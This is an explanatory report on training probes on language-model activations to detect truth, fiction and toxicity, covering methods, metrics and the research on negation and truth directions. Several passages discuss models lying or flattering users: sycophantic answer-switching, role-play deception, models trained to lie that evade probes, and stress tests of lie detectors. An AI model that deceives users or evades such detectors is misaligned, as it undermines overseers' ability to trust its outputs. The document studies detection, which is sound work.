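# Detecting truth, fiction and toxicity from a language model's internal activations

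## How is a classifier trained on a language model's activations?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. In doing so, it produces many intermediate numbers, called activations. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, researchers can record its activations while it processes a sentence. They can then train a small classifier, called a probe, on these recordings. The probes in this report classify text by whether it is true, whether it belongs to fiction or to the real world, and whether it is toxic, meaning insulting, hateful or threatening.

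Researchers study probes for both practical and scientific reasons. A probe takes little extra computation to run alongside the model and might flag a falsehood or an insult that a check of the output would miss. If a model's activations separate true statements from false ones, the model may also represent truth in some sense, or it may represent something that usually accompanies truth, such as how familiar a sentence sounds. Much of the literature is a debate about which of these explanations is correct.

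The name "probe" comes from work on image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate classifier to each layer of several image networks. They compared the classifiers to thermometers because they take readings at many points without changing the network. Belinkov (2021), in the critical review *Probing Classifiers*, dates the first such studies in language research to 2015, when researchers trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties.

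### Tokens, layers and neurons

Before a language model processes a text, a program splits the text into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments with no meaning of their own. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers.

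Each layer has two parts. The attention block brings information from earlier tokens into the vector of the current one, so that "bat" loses its animal associations if "baseball" came earlier. The feed-forward block, also called the MLP, then works on each token's vector separately. Both blocks compute a new vector and add it to the one already there. The running total is the residual stream, and after layer $\ell$ it is

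$$h_\ell = e + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k),$$

where $e$ is the token's embedding and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks of layer $k$. When a study speaks of "the activation at layer 15", it usually means this vector for one particular token.

Neurons are the units inside the feed-forward block. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, write the block's output as

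$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i.$$

Neuron $i$ has two fixed vectors, $k_i$ and $v_i$. Its activation is the dot product of $k_i$ and the residual stream $x$, passed through a non-linear function $\sigma$. The neuron then adds $v_i$, multiplied by this activation, to the stream. Lee and colleagues worked with GPT-2 medium, a small model with 24 layers, 4,096 neurons per layer and a residual stream of 1,024 numbers. A ten-token sentence therefore yields 240 residual-stream vectors, or nearly a quarter of a million numbers. Most probing studies use the residual stream rather than single neurons, because a property may lie along a direction that combines many neurons instead of belonging to any one.

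### From a labelled text to one vector

Training starts with labeled texts. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) generated simple statements from templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", with one true and one false version for each city. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements, so that a statement ending in "China" would be no more likely to be true than any other. For toxicity, Lee and colleagues used a public collection of 561,808 online comments already labeled toxic or non-toxic.

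Next the researcher runs each text through the model once (a forward pass) and stores the activations. The model's parameters do not change. Which activations are stored depends partly on the software. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that, for two common model families, a widely used library returns a list of vectors that begins with the raw embeddings and ends with a last layer that has already been rescaled. A researcher who overlooks this may compare rescaled activations from the last layer with unrescaled ones from earlier layers.

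That leaves the choice of layer and of token, since a probe usually takes in a single vector per text.

Researchers usually choose the layer with a sweep, in which they fit a probe at every layer, or every few layers, and keep the layer whose probe does best on texts set aside for that choice. Alain and Bengio found that in ResNet-50, an image network, the probe's error fell almost steadily with depth, from 94% after the first block to 31% after the sixteenth. But their probes predicted the image classes that the network was trained to output. Language models aren't trained to output "true" or "false" as their final result, and truth probes tend to do best nearer the middle. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fixed the layer in advance at about 0.44 of the model's depth in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. In a later sweep over ten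 depths, that layer's AUROC (a score defined below), averaged over three concepts, was within 0.004 of the best in every model. If the texts used to pick the layer also supply the final score, that score will be too high, because the winning layer's lead is partly due to chance.

Marks and Tegmark used a different method, called patching, to choose which vector to use. They gave the 13-billion-parameter model LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". They stored the activations from the Toronto version, then reran the Chicago version, replacing one vector at a time with its Toronto counterpart, and measured how far the output moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Some of the influential vectors were at the city's name, and some were at the end of the prompt, where the model's answer was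 already forming. The rest were at the end of the statement and its full stop. Marks and Tegmark interpreted this last group as holding information about the whole statement, and used the vector at the full stop in layer 15.

Using the activations at the full stop is one version of the last-token method, which can fail in a way that is easy to miss. Chat models wrap the user's text in fixed markers, so the literal last token may be a line break that is identical in every prompt. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) studied short-term and long-term preferences in a Qwen3 model. A probe on that line break reached about 93% accuracy, while a probe on the last token of the actual text reached 99.2%.

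Instead of picking one token, researchers can average. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives the formula for a probe that scores every token and takes the mean,

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j,$$

which for a linear probe is the same as scoring the average vector. The evidence on which method is better is mixed. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tried the last token, the average and every token separately on Llama-3.3-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, and settled on the average. For probes of a model's preferences among tasks, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports the reverse on Gemma-3-27B: the average over the task text did visibly worse than any of three tokens at the boundary of the user's turn. One plausible reason is that an answer spreads its content over many tokens,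 while the end of a prompt is a place where the model has to have gathered what it needs.

Training on every token separately gives far more examples, but each token inherits the label of its whole text, which makes little sense for truth. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, point out that nothing in "The city of Riga is in Latvia" is true or false until "Latvia" appears. They also object to the last-token method, because the model may not carry the signal forward to the full stop. Marks and Tegmark's patching results give this some support. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the full stop held the relevant information for statements about cities but not for statements about Spanish words. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead treat each sentence as a bag of tokens, only some of which matter. They fit a first classifier to the bags and use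 it to find the highest-scoring tokens. They count these tokens as positive examples only if they are in the part that completes the statement, then fit the final classifier on the new labels.

### Fitting the probe

Each text is now a vector $x$ with a label $y$, 1 for true and 0 for false. Logistic regression turns the vector into a probability:

$$p(x) = \sigma(w^\top x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

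The weights $w$ define a direction in activation space, $w^\top x$ measures how far along that direction a text's activations lie, and $b$ sets the boundary between "false" and "true". Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ step by step to minimise the cross-entropy loss, $-\sum_i [\,y_i \log p(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p(x_i))\,]$, which is largest for confident mistakes.

The difference-of-means probe, which Marks and Tegmark call a mass-mean probe, needs no such search. The researcher averages the activations of the true statements ($\mu^+$) and of the false ones ($\mu^-$) and subtracts:

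$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-.$$

The score of a text is $\theta^\top x$, and a natural threshold is the score of the point halfway between the two averages.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two true statements are at (2,5) and (4,7), and two false ones are at (1,1) and (3,3). The averages are (3,6) and (2,2), so the direction from false to true is their difference, (1,4). The point halfway between the averages is (2.5,4), which scores 1 × 2.5 + 4 × 4 = 18.5 along this direction, and this is the threshold. A new statement at (3,4) scores 1 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 19, so the probe classes it as true.

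Logistic regression would classify the new point as false. When a straight line can separate the classes perfectly and training doesn't penalize large weights, logistic regression approaches the line that separates them by the widest margin. Here that gives the direction (−1,2) and a threshold of 5.5. The new point scores −3 + 8 = 5, which is below the threshold.

The two methods give different directions because of how the points spread within each class. In both classes the two points differ by (2,2), so moving up and to the right has nothing to do with truth. The difference of means ignores this spread, while logistic regression tilts its direction to reduce the spread's effect on the score. Multiplying $\theta$ by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the activations vary inside each class, makes the same correction explicitly. Marks and Tegmark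 prove that logistic regression gives exactly $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$ when the classes are bell-shaped with the same covariance and the data is unlimited. In practice $\Sigma$ has thousands of rows, more than the number of examples, so it has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker therefore use $(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\theta$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. A very large $\lambda$ gives back the plain difference of means, and a small one applies nearly the full correction.

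The tilt helps on new texts of the same kind as the training texts. Marks and Tegmark argue that it can also lead away from the direction along which the model encodes truth, if another feature overlaps with that direction. They apply the correction only when the test and training texts come from the same dataset.

### Testing and scoring

A probe's score on its training texts is nearly meaningless, because a linear probe in 1,024 dimensions can almost always separate 1,000 texts perfectly, even if their labels are random. Researchers therefore hold out some texts for testing. Marks and Tegmark train on 80% of a dataset and test on the rest, and Lee and colleagues hold out 10%. Ying and colleagues use five-fold cross-validation, in which they split the data into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test set.

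This kind of held-out test draws its texts from the same source as the training data. Transfer is a harder test, in which a probe trained only on sentences about cities must classify sentences about another topic, such as Spanish vocabulary, as true or false. Any cue that happens to accompany truth in the city sentences will also help on held-out city sentences, but it may be absent or reversed in other topics. A probe can therefore score almost perfectly on held-out texts and still transfer poorly.

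Three metrics are common. The first is accuracy, the share of statements that the probe classifies correctly. Suppose the probe uses the threshold of 18.5 from the example on six held-out statements, and the true ones score 19, 24 and 30 while the false ones score 12, 15 and 20. It classifies five of the six correctly, an accuracy of 0.83. Accuracy is misleading when one class is much larger than the other. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych, 2025) reports an accuracy of 0.822 for a probe on the small model Pythia 70M, the same as the baseline accuracy on that data.

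AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly picked true statement scores above a randomly picked false one. The six statements form nine such pairs, and only one is in the wrong order (19 against 20), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. A value of 0.5 is guessing, and the Pythia probe's 0.551 is close to that. A value of 0 means that every false statement scores above every true one. The curve plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms at every possible threshold. Because AUROC doesn't depend on any single threshold, adding 20 to all six scores would leave it at 0.89, while accuracy at the old threshold would fall to one half. Scores can shift like this in transfer, so a high AUROC there does not guarantee a usable detector.

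The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) works on the counts of true positives (TP), true negatives (TN), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for chance. In the example it is $6/\sqrt{72}$, about 0.71. Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, prefer it because it is high only when the classifier finds most positives and most negatives, and its positive and negative verdicts are both usually correct. AUROC doesn't measure how often a positive verdict is correct. Scores from different metrics are not directly comparable. For example, with balanced classes and evenly spread errors, an accuracy of 0.9 is an MCC of 0.8.

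### Why researchers keep the probe simple

A large neural network trained on the activations would often score higher than a linear probe, but it might learn the task by itself. Belinkov describes a test for this by Hewitt and Liang, who gave probes a control task with randomised labels that could only be solved by memorisation. Linear probes mostly did well on the real task and badly on the control, while non-linear probes did well on both, which suggests that some of the non-linear probes' accuracy came from their capacity to memorise. Pimentel and colleagues, also discussed in Belinkov's review, disagree with limiting probes in this way. They argue that measuring how much information the activations hold requires the most powerful probe available.

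No layer can add information about the input that earlier layers lacked, but layers can change the form of that information. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion printed as raw computer code. The code contains all the information in the picture, but a person couldn't quickly recognize the lion from it. A linear probe tests whether the information has reached a form that a single weighted sum can pick up, which later parts of the network could also easily use.

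A good held-out score shows that a linear probe can read the label from the activations at that layer and token, for texts of that kind. It doesn't show that training put the information there. Alain and Bengio found that on handwritten digits, an untrained network with random parameters cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. The wording alone might also give the label away, so the probe needs a text-only baseline for comparison. Nor does a good score show that the model uses the direction, which researchers test by steering: they add the direction to the activations and watch the output. A poor score is even weaker evidence, since the information may be at another layer or in a non-linear form.

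### What the labels describe

A probe learns to predict its labels, and the label "true" can describe quite different things. In Marks and Tegmark's data, it records whether a sentence that the model reads, but did not write, matches the world. Lee and colleagues' toxicity labels also describe text that the model reads, but they record a reader's judgement instead of a fact.

Other studies label text that the model writes. Ying and colleagues take activations from the tokens of the model's own answers, including answers in scenarios that encourage it to lie. A false sentence in such text doesn't have to come from an error inside the model. For example, Marks and Tegmark note that "Paris is in Egypt" is a compliant reply to the prompt "Answer this question incorrectly: what country is Paris in?", and they exclude such cases from their data.

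The hardest thing to label is what the model itself believes, if that is the right word. Anyone with a map can label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" false, but Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad note that a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau may have no basis for judging the statement. A probe trained on that label then learns what the researchers know, not what the model does. The available substitutes are all based on the model's output. Tamoyan and colleagues gave a model an incomplete fact, such as a film without its director. They labeled the fact "known" if more of the correct answer's tokens were among the model's 500 most likely candidates than in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary, and "forgotten" if the reverse was true. Their probe used the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and reached an AUROC of about 0.90 on held-out facts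 for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

Ying and colleagues asked a model science and mathematics questions with no context and treated its answers as its true beliefs. They then asked again, adding a biography of a user with expert credentials who favoured a particular answer, and labelled the reply a lie if the model switched to the user's choice. These labels may be wrong, because the model may have been unsure of its first answer, and switching to agree with someone who has a doctorate in the subject could be either flattery or a sensible response to new evidence.

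## Can a classifier tell true statements from false ones?

Classifiers can usually tell whether a short factual statement is true. The better ones correctly classify more than 90% of statements on topics absent from their training data. But early classifiers failed badly on sentences containing the word "not", and much of the research since 2023 has tried to explain why.

### The first datasets

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It’s Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) begins with a reason to expect language models to represent whether statements are true. A model predicts how a text will continue, and the continuation can depend on whether a statement is true. After "The sun orbits the Earth", the next sentence may well explain that this is an old misconception, whereas after "The Earth orbits the sun" it is more likely to move on to other planets. Distinguishing true statements from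 false ones would therefore help a model predict text, so its activations should contain information about truth.

Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five topics, they took true statements from tables and made false ones by substituting a value from another row, such as giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. For scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and their opposites. Two people checked these statements, and Azaria and Mitchell dropped the 48 that either person questioned.

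They used two models with 32 layers each, OPT-6.7b and LLaMA2-7b, and probed five of the layers, from the middle to the last. The probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers, which made it more flexible than a linear probe. They always trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so every score measures transfer to a new topic.

The classifier did best on OPT-6.7b's 20th layer, with an average accuracy of 71%. Accuracy ranged from 61% on animals to 81% on cities and companies. Across the two models, the averages ranged from 71% to 83%. The OPT result is modest, since guessing gives 50%, but the alternatives did much worse. The same classifier scored 54% on sentence vectors from BERT, an earlier language model. Showing OPT a few labelled examples and asking it whether a statement was true also gave 54%. Comparing the probability of a statement after "It is true that"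 with its probability after "It is false that" gave 56%. OPT's activations therefore contained information about truth that barely showed in its answers.

Marks and Tegmark thought some of these statements were confusing, and wanted data whose wording could not be blamed for a failure. Besides their city statements, they wrote translations ("The Spanish word 'uno' means 'one'") and comparisons of two numbers. They also negated the city and Spanish statements with "not", and joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or". Each dataset used one template and one topic, so little varied within it except truth.

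Before training any probe, the researchers examined the activations with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, without using labels. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, true and false statements formed visibly separate groups along the top two directions. The groups appeared in the early-middle layers, and somewhat later for more complex sentences such as those with "and". This is good evidence that truth, or something very close to it, has a large effect on the activations, though the datasets were built to make that effect easy to see.

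True and false number comparisons separated more consistently in larger models. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether the word "eighty" occurred. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false comparisons separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both types separated in the same direction. Probes also transferred better in the two larger models, where a probe trained only on number comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish statements correctly.

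Marks and Tegmark concluded that larger models represent more abstract properties, possibly including truth, but they compared only three sizes of one model family, which is weak evidence for a trend. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) compared 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. It found that lie detectors improved with model capability when a prompt elicited the lie, but activation probes did much worse on models trained to lie.

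### The failure on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on LLaMA 30b, a model with 60 layers. They added a dataset of statements about capitals and kept the best of ten probes for each test. On affirmative statements the results looked fine, with accuracies between 69% and 97%. (The highest scores were on capitals, which overlap heavily with the cities in the training data.)

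They then negated statements about scientific facts and companies, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the new statements were true. The table gives the accuracies at the three layers they tried.

| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, affirmative | 0.810 | 0.821 | 0.826 |
| Facts, negated | 0.373 | 0.373 | 0.408 |
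| Facts, negated, after wider training | 0.601 | 0.568 | 0.526 |
| Companies, affirmative | 0.742 | 0.766 | 0.722 |
| Companies, negated | 0.431 | 0.460 | 0.555 |
| Companies, negated, after wider training | 0.596 | 0.629 | 0.567 |

Five of the six probes trained only on affirmative statements did worse than chance on negated ones. A probe with 37% accuracy on balanced data is still informative, because reversing its predictions would give 63%. The probes had learned a feature that correlated with truth in affirmative statements and, to some extent, with falsehood in negated ones.

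For the "wider training" rows, Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative versions of the test statements to the training data, plus negated statements from the other topic. The probes' accuracy rose to slightly above chance. They concluded that the original probes were probably not reading a representation of truth. They expected more negated examples to produce better probes, but doubted that supervised training would ever guarantee the right feature, since a probe can always learn some other regularity that coincides with truth in the training data.

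To explain this, Marks and Tegmark proposed that the activations encode two features, truth and "close association", the sense in which "Beijing" and "China" belong together. The two features match in affirmative sentences about cities but differ in "The city of Beijing is not in China", which is false even though the names belong together. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences cannot tell the features apart, while a probe trained on both kinds of sentence has to in order to classify them correctly. Adding negated city statements to the training data improved transfer, mainly to negated Spanish statements. It was still unclear whether the models had one truth direction for all statements or separate directions for affirmative and negated ones.

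### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, answered with a simple equation. They call the property of being affirmative or negated the statement's polarity, and approximate each activation as

$$\hat{a} = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation over the statement's dataset, $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive truth direction $t_P$ does the same for affirmative statements, but it is reversed when the statement contains a negation, so that true negated statements lie at its "false" end.

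A small example shows how this produces the failure on negations. Let $t_G$ have length 1 and $t_P$ length 2, and let them be orthogonal (at right angles), so that $t_G \cdot t_G = 1$, $t_P \cdot t_P = 4$ and $t_G \cdot t_P = 0$. After subtracting $\mu$, a true affirmative statement has the activation $t_G + t_P$ and a false one has $-t_G - t_P$. A difference-of-means probe trained on these two classes points along $t_G + t_P$ (the factor of 2 only changes the scale). Its score for a true affirmative statement is

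$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G + t_P) = 1 + 4 = 5,$$

and its score for a true negated statement, whose activation is $t_G - t_P$, is

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = 1 - 4 = -3.$$

| Statement | $\tau$ | $p$ | Activation minus $\mu$ | Score, probe trained on affirmative statements | Score, probe along $t_G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | $t_G + t_P$ | +5 | +1 |
| Paris is in Italy. | −1 | +1 | $-t_G - t_P$ | −5 | −1 |
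| Paris is not in Italy. | +1 | −1 | $t_G - t_P$ | −3 | +1 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | $-t_G + t_P$ | +3 | −1 |

The probe separates true from false affirmative statements perfectly, but it ranks every false negated statement above every true one (AUROC 0). In general, a true negated statement scores $|t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$, whether or not the directions are orthogonal, because the cross terms cancel. The probe therefore inverts negated statements when $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$ and classifies them correctly when $t_G$ is longer. If the two have the same length, all negated statements score 0 and the probe does no better than chance on them.

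The equation also shows why adding negated statements helps. With equal numbers of both polarities, the average true activation is halfway between $t_G + t_P$ and $t_G - t_P$, so the polarity-sensitive part cancels, leaving $t_G$. The last column shows the resulting probe's scores.

The product $\tau p$ is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both sentences about Italy. So $t_P$ tracks whether the two names belong together, even when the sentence denies the link. Marks and Tegmark's "close association" gives the same values for every sentence of this form, so fitting the equation cannot distinguish the two descriptions. The probability of a sentence as text follows the same pattern. Marks and Tegmark found that the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement correlates with its truth at 0.85 for city statements, but at −0.63 for negated ones. After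 "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives France the highest probability of any country.

Bürger and colleagues used least squares to fit the equation's two directions to the recorded activations. They mostly used the chat version of LLaMA3-8B, at layer 12 of 32, where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each class. They held out one topic at a time for testing. Along $t_G$, the AUROC was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. Along $t_P$, it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, as the equation implies. A similar pair of directions appeared in the five other models they examined, which had 7 to 27 billion parameters.

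They also checked whether two directions were enough. To remove variation unrelated to truth, they averaged the true and the false activations separately for each topic, then applied principal component analysis to the averages. For affirmative statements alone, one component explained about 60% of the variance. With negated statements included, two components together explained more than 60%, and these lay almost exactly along $t_G$ and $t_P$. Adding statements with "and" or "or", and statements translated into German, produced no sizeable third component. In the raw activations, the same two components explained only about 10% of the variance, so most of the variance is unrelated to truth.

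Some truth-related information remained outside the two directions. A probe trained on activations with both directions removed could still separate true city statements from false ones, but it failed on other topics. Bürger and colleagues took this to suggest that some features track truth in only one topic, and recommended training on equal numbers of statements from each topic. They claim the truth subspace has at least two dimensions and leave open whether other kinds of statement would add more.

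Finally, they built a classifier that uses $t_G$ and a separate direction for polarity, because affirmative and negated statements need slightly different thresholds. On unseen topics it reached 93.9%, while ordinary logistic regression trained on the same mix of statements reached 94.6%. For simple statements, balanced training data therefore mattered more than the new method. The new classifier did better on lies told in role-play, for example by an estate agent hiding a termite problem from a buyer. It classified 94% of these replies correctly, against 79% for logistic regression and 90.5% for a difference-of-means probe. This test used only 104 replies, which one of the researchers had sorted by hand into clear lies and clear truths. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin, Bürger and colleagues tested eight existing probes on models playing characters with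 false beliefs, and many of the probes failed.

### How the directions change from layer to layer

The equation describes one layer at a time, and the lengths of the two vectors can change between layers. Marks and Tegmark had already seen signs of this in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the axis that separates true from false city statements points the opposite way from the axis for their negations. The two are roughly at right angles at layer 12 and line up in later layers. In Bürger and colleagues' terms, these axes are $t_G + t_P$ and $t_G - t_P$, and their dot product is again $|t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$. So $t_P$ must be longer than $t_G$ in early layers, about the same length at layer 12, and shorter after that.

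Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a logistic-regression probe on affirmative city statements at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on held-out affirmative city statements. On negated city statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements higher than true ones. Probes trained on the same data in the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

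They also computed the share of truth-related variance that each direction explained. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 0.38 and $t_G$ about 0.1. At layer 12 each explained about 0.33, and by the middle layers $t_G$ dominated and $t_P$'s share had shrunk. If the directions are orthogonal, each one's share is proportional to the square of its length, so at layer 7 $t_P$ would be about 1.9 times as long as $t_G$, close to the ratio of 2 in the worked example. Because the shares are equal at layer 12, a probe trained there on affirmative statements should be at chance on negated ones. Bürger and colleagues found that such a probe failed to separate true negated statements from false ones at layer 12 of the closely related LLaMA3-8B.

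Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture captures a transitional stage of the model's processing, not a fixed property of how models encode truth. Plausibly, the early layers compute whether "Paris" and "France" go together, and later layers combine this result with the effect of "not". The early probes seem to capture this association between the names. Poulis and colleagues describe them as capturing sentence polarity, but polarity alone could not separate "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Italy", since both are affirmative.

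This account does not explain the original failure. Levinstein and Herrmann took activations from layers 52 to 60 of a 60-layer model, and $t_G$ should have become dominant well before these layers, yet most of their probes did worse than chance on negations. A poorly placed threshold cannot explain this either, because if a probe ranks most true statements above most false ones, a bad threshold lowers its accuracy on balanced data towards 50%, not to 37%. Their model was older and their probes were non-linear. Either difference might matter, but no experiment has separated their effects.

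The layer also matters for statements that a model has to work out rather than recall. Poulis and colleagues found that truth became readable in much later layers for equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" than for statements about cities. At layer 12, a probe trained and tested on such equations had an AUROC of about 0.65. A probe trained and tested on counting statements, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names, reached 0.82 at layer 25, well below the near-perfect scores on single facts.

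### Why training might produce a truth direction

None of these results explains why a model trained only to predict text should encode truth along a straight line. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax, for example, may go on to say that the Earth is flat. A model that distinguishes these two kinds of text can predict the next claim better. The idea is close to Azaria and Mitchell's original argument but specific enough to build and test.

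The evidence from real text comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked events as certain to be true or certain to be false. About 2.1% of these events were false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict (0.09% of pairs against 0.044%). This is weak support, because the labels concern whether an event happened, so an accurate report that a merger had fallen through would also seem to count as "false".

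The main experiment is a toy. Each training example has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, along the lines of "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability $\rho$, both attributes are correct. Otherwise the generator replaces both with random ones. The first pair therefore reveals whether the second can be trusted, and a model that uses this clue can lower its average prediction loss on the last token by up to

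$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits, once the number of possible attributes is large. The saving is 1 bit when half of the examples are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

The model has a single layer with one attention head, followed by a normalisation step that rescales each vector to a standard length. A simplified version, which Ravfogel and colleagues analyse mathematically, shows how the model could detect a false pair. The attention head adds a contribution from the subject to one from the attribute. The subject contributes the vector for its memorised attribute, minus its own vector. The attribute contributes the vector for the subject it belongs to, minus its own vector. If the pair is correct, the two contributions cancel and the sum is 0. For the false pair "capital of France, Rome", the sum is the vectors for "Paris" and "capital of Italy",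 minus those for "capital of France" and "Rome". If these four vectors each have length 1 and are all orthogonal, the squared length of the sum is 4.

The leftovers from false pairs are longer than those from true pairs, but they point in many directions, with the true pairs in the middle. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that in this model no linear probe can therefore separate the classes before normalisation, but that one can afterwards. Normalisation shrinks longer vectors more, so whatever part all the vectors share ends up larger for true pairs than for false ones, and a linear probe can detect that difference. The same rescaling makes the model more confident about the second attribute after a true pair and less confident after a false one, which is how the truth signal lowers the loss.

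When they trained all the parameters, with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and $\rho = 0.99$, learning had two phases. Within about 1,000 batches, the model had memorised the facts and predicted the correct attribute with near certainty, even in false sequences, where this was the wrong prediction. A linear probe could not separate true sequences from false ones until about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, when it abruptly began to do so. At about the same time, the model became less confident in false sequences. The second phase came later when a larger share of the examples were true. It still occurred when 99.9% were true, but not when all of them were.

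They repeated the experiment with ordinary sentences from CounterFact, a public dataset of simple factual claims, on small transformers of 2, 5 and 9 layers with feed-forward blocks. They paired sentences so that both were true or both false, and trained on one type of fact at a time. Memorisation again came first, and linear separation of true and false sentences came later.

In a pretrained model, Ravfogel and colleagues could only check whether the behaviour fits the hypothesis. They gave LLaMA3-8B sentences about which language a person speaks, each preceded by either two true or two false sentences. After the false ones, the probability of the correct language fell by a factor of about 4.5. A linear probe separated true from false sentences of this kind with more than 95% accuracy in all the middle and late layers. The drop in probability fits the hypothesis, but a model that had learned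 to track a text's reliability in some other way would behave the same. They say that the toy model's mechanism probably does not operate in real models, and offer the toy model as a proof of concept.

The toy model narrows down what "truth" could mean in these experiments. It has no access to the world, so a true attribute is the one that usually follows a given subject in the training data. A misconception repeated often enough would count as true. Marks and Tegmark concede that their own data cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" either, because the data include only uncontroversial statements.

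### Truth neurons

All of these studies look for directions that combine thousands of numbers. In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked whether the information can be traced to individual units instead. They use "neuron" broadly, for units in both the attention and feed-forward blocks.

Their data come from TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions designed to attract popular but wrong answers. Each prompt shows a question with one correct and one incorrect answer, labelled A and B in random order, and asks the model to choose. Li and colleagues keep only the questions that the model answers correctly. For each neuron they then calculate how much it contributes to the probability of each answer, using a method called integrated gradients:

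$$\mathrm{Attr}(n) = (n^{\text{input}} - n^{\text{baseline}})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial n}\, d\alpha.$$

As the neuron's activation moves from a baseline value ($\alpha = 0$) to its actual value ($\alpha = 1$), the integral averages how much the answer's probability $f$ changes per unit of activation. In practice, a sum over 20 steps approximates the integral. If the activation rises by 3 and the correct answer's probability rises by 0.02 per unit on average, the neuron's contribution to that answer is 0.06. If its contribution to the wrong answer is −0.04, the difference is 0.10. A large positive difference marks a candidate truth neuron.

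Li and colleagues then use half of the questions to select neurons that are among the strongest on at least 40% of the examples. On the other half, they test whether the average difference is reliably above zero, correcting for the large number of neurons tested. Splitting the questions guards against inflated scores, as using separate texts does in a layer sweep.

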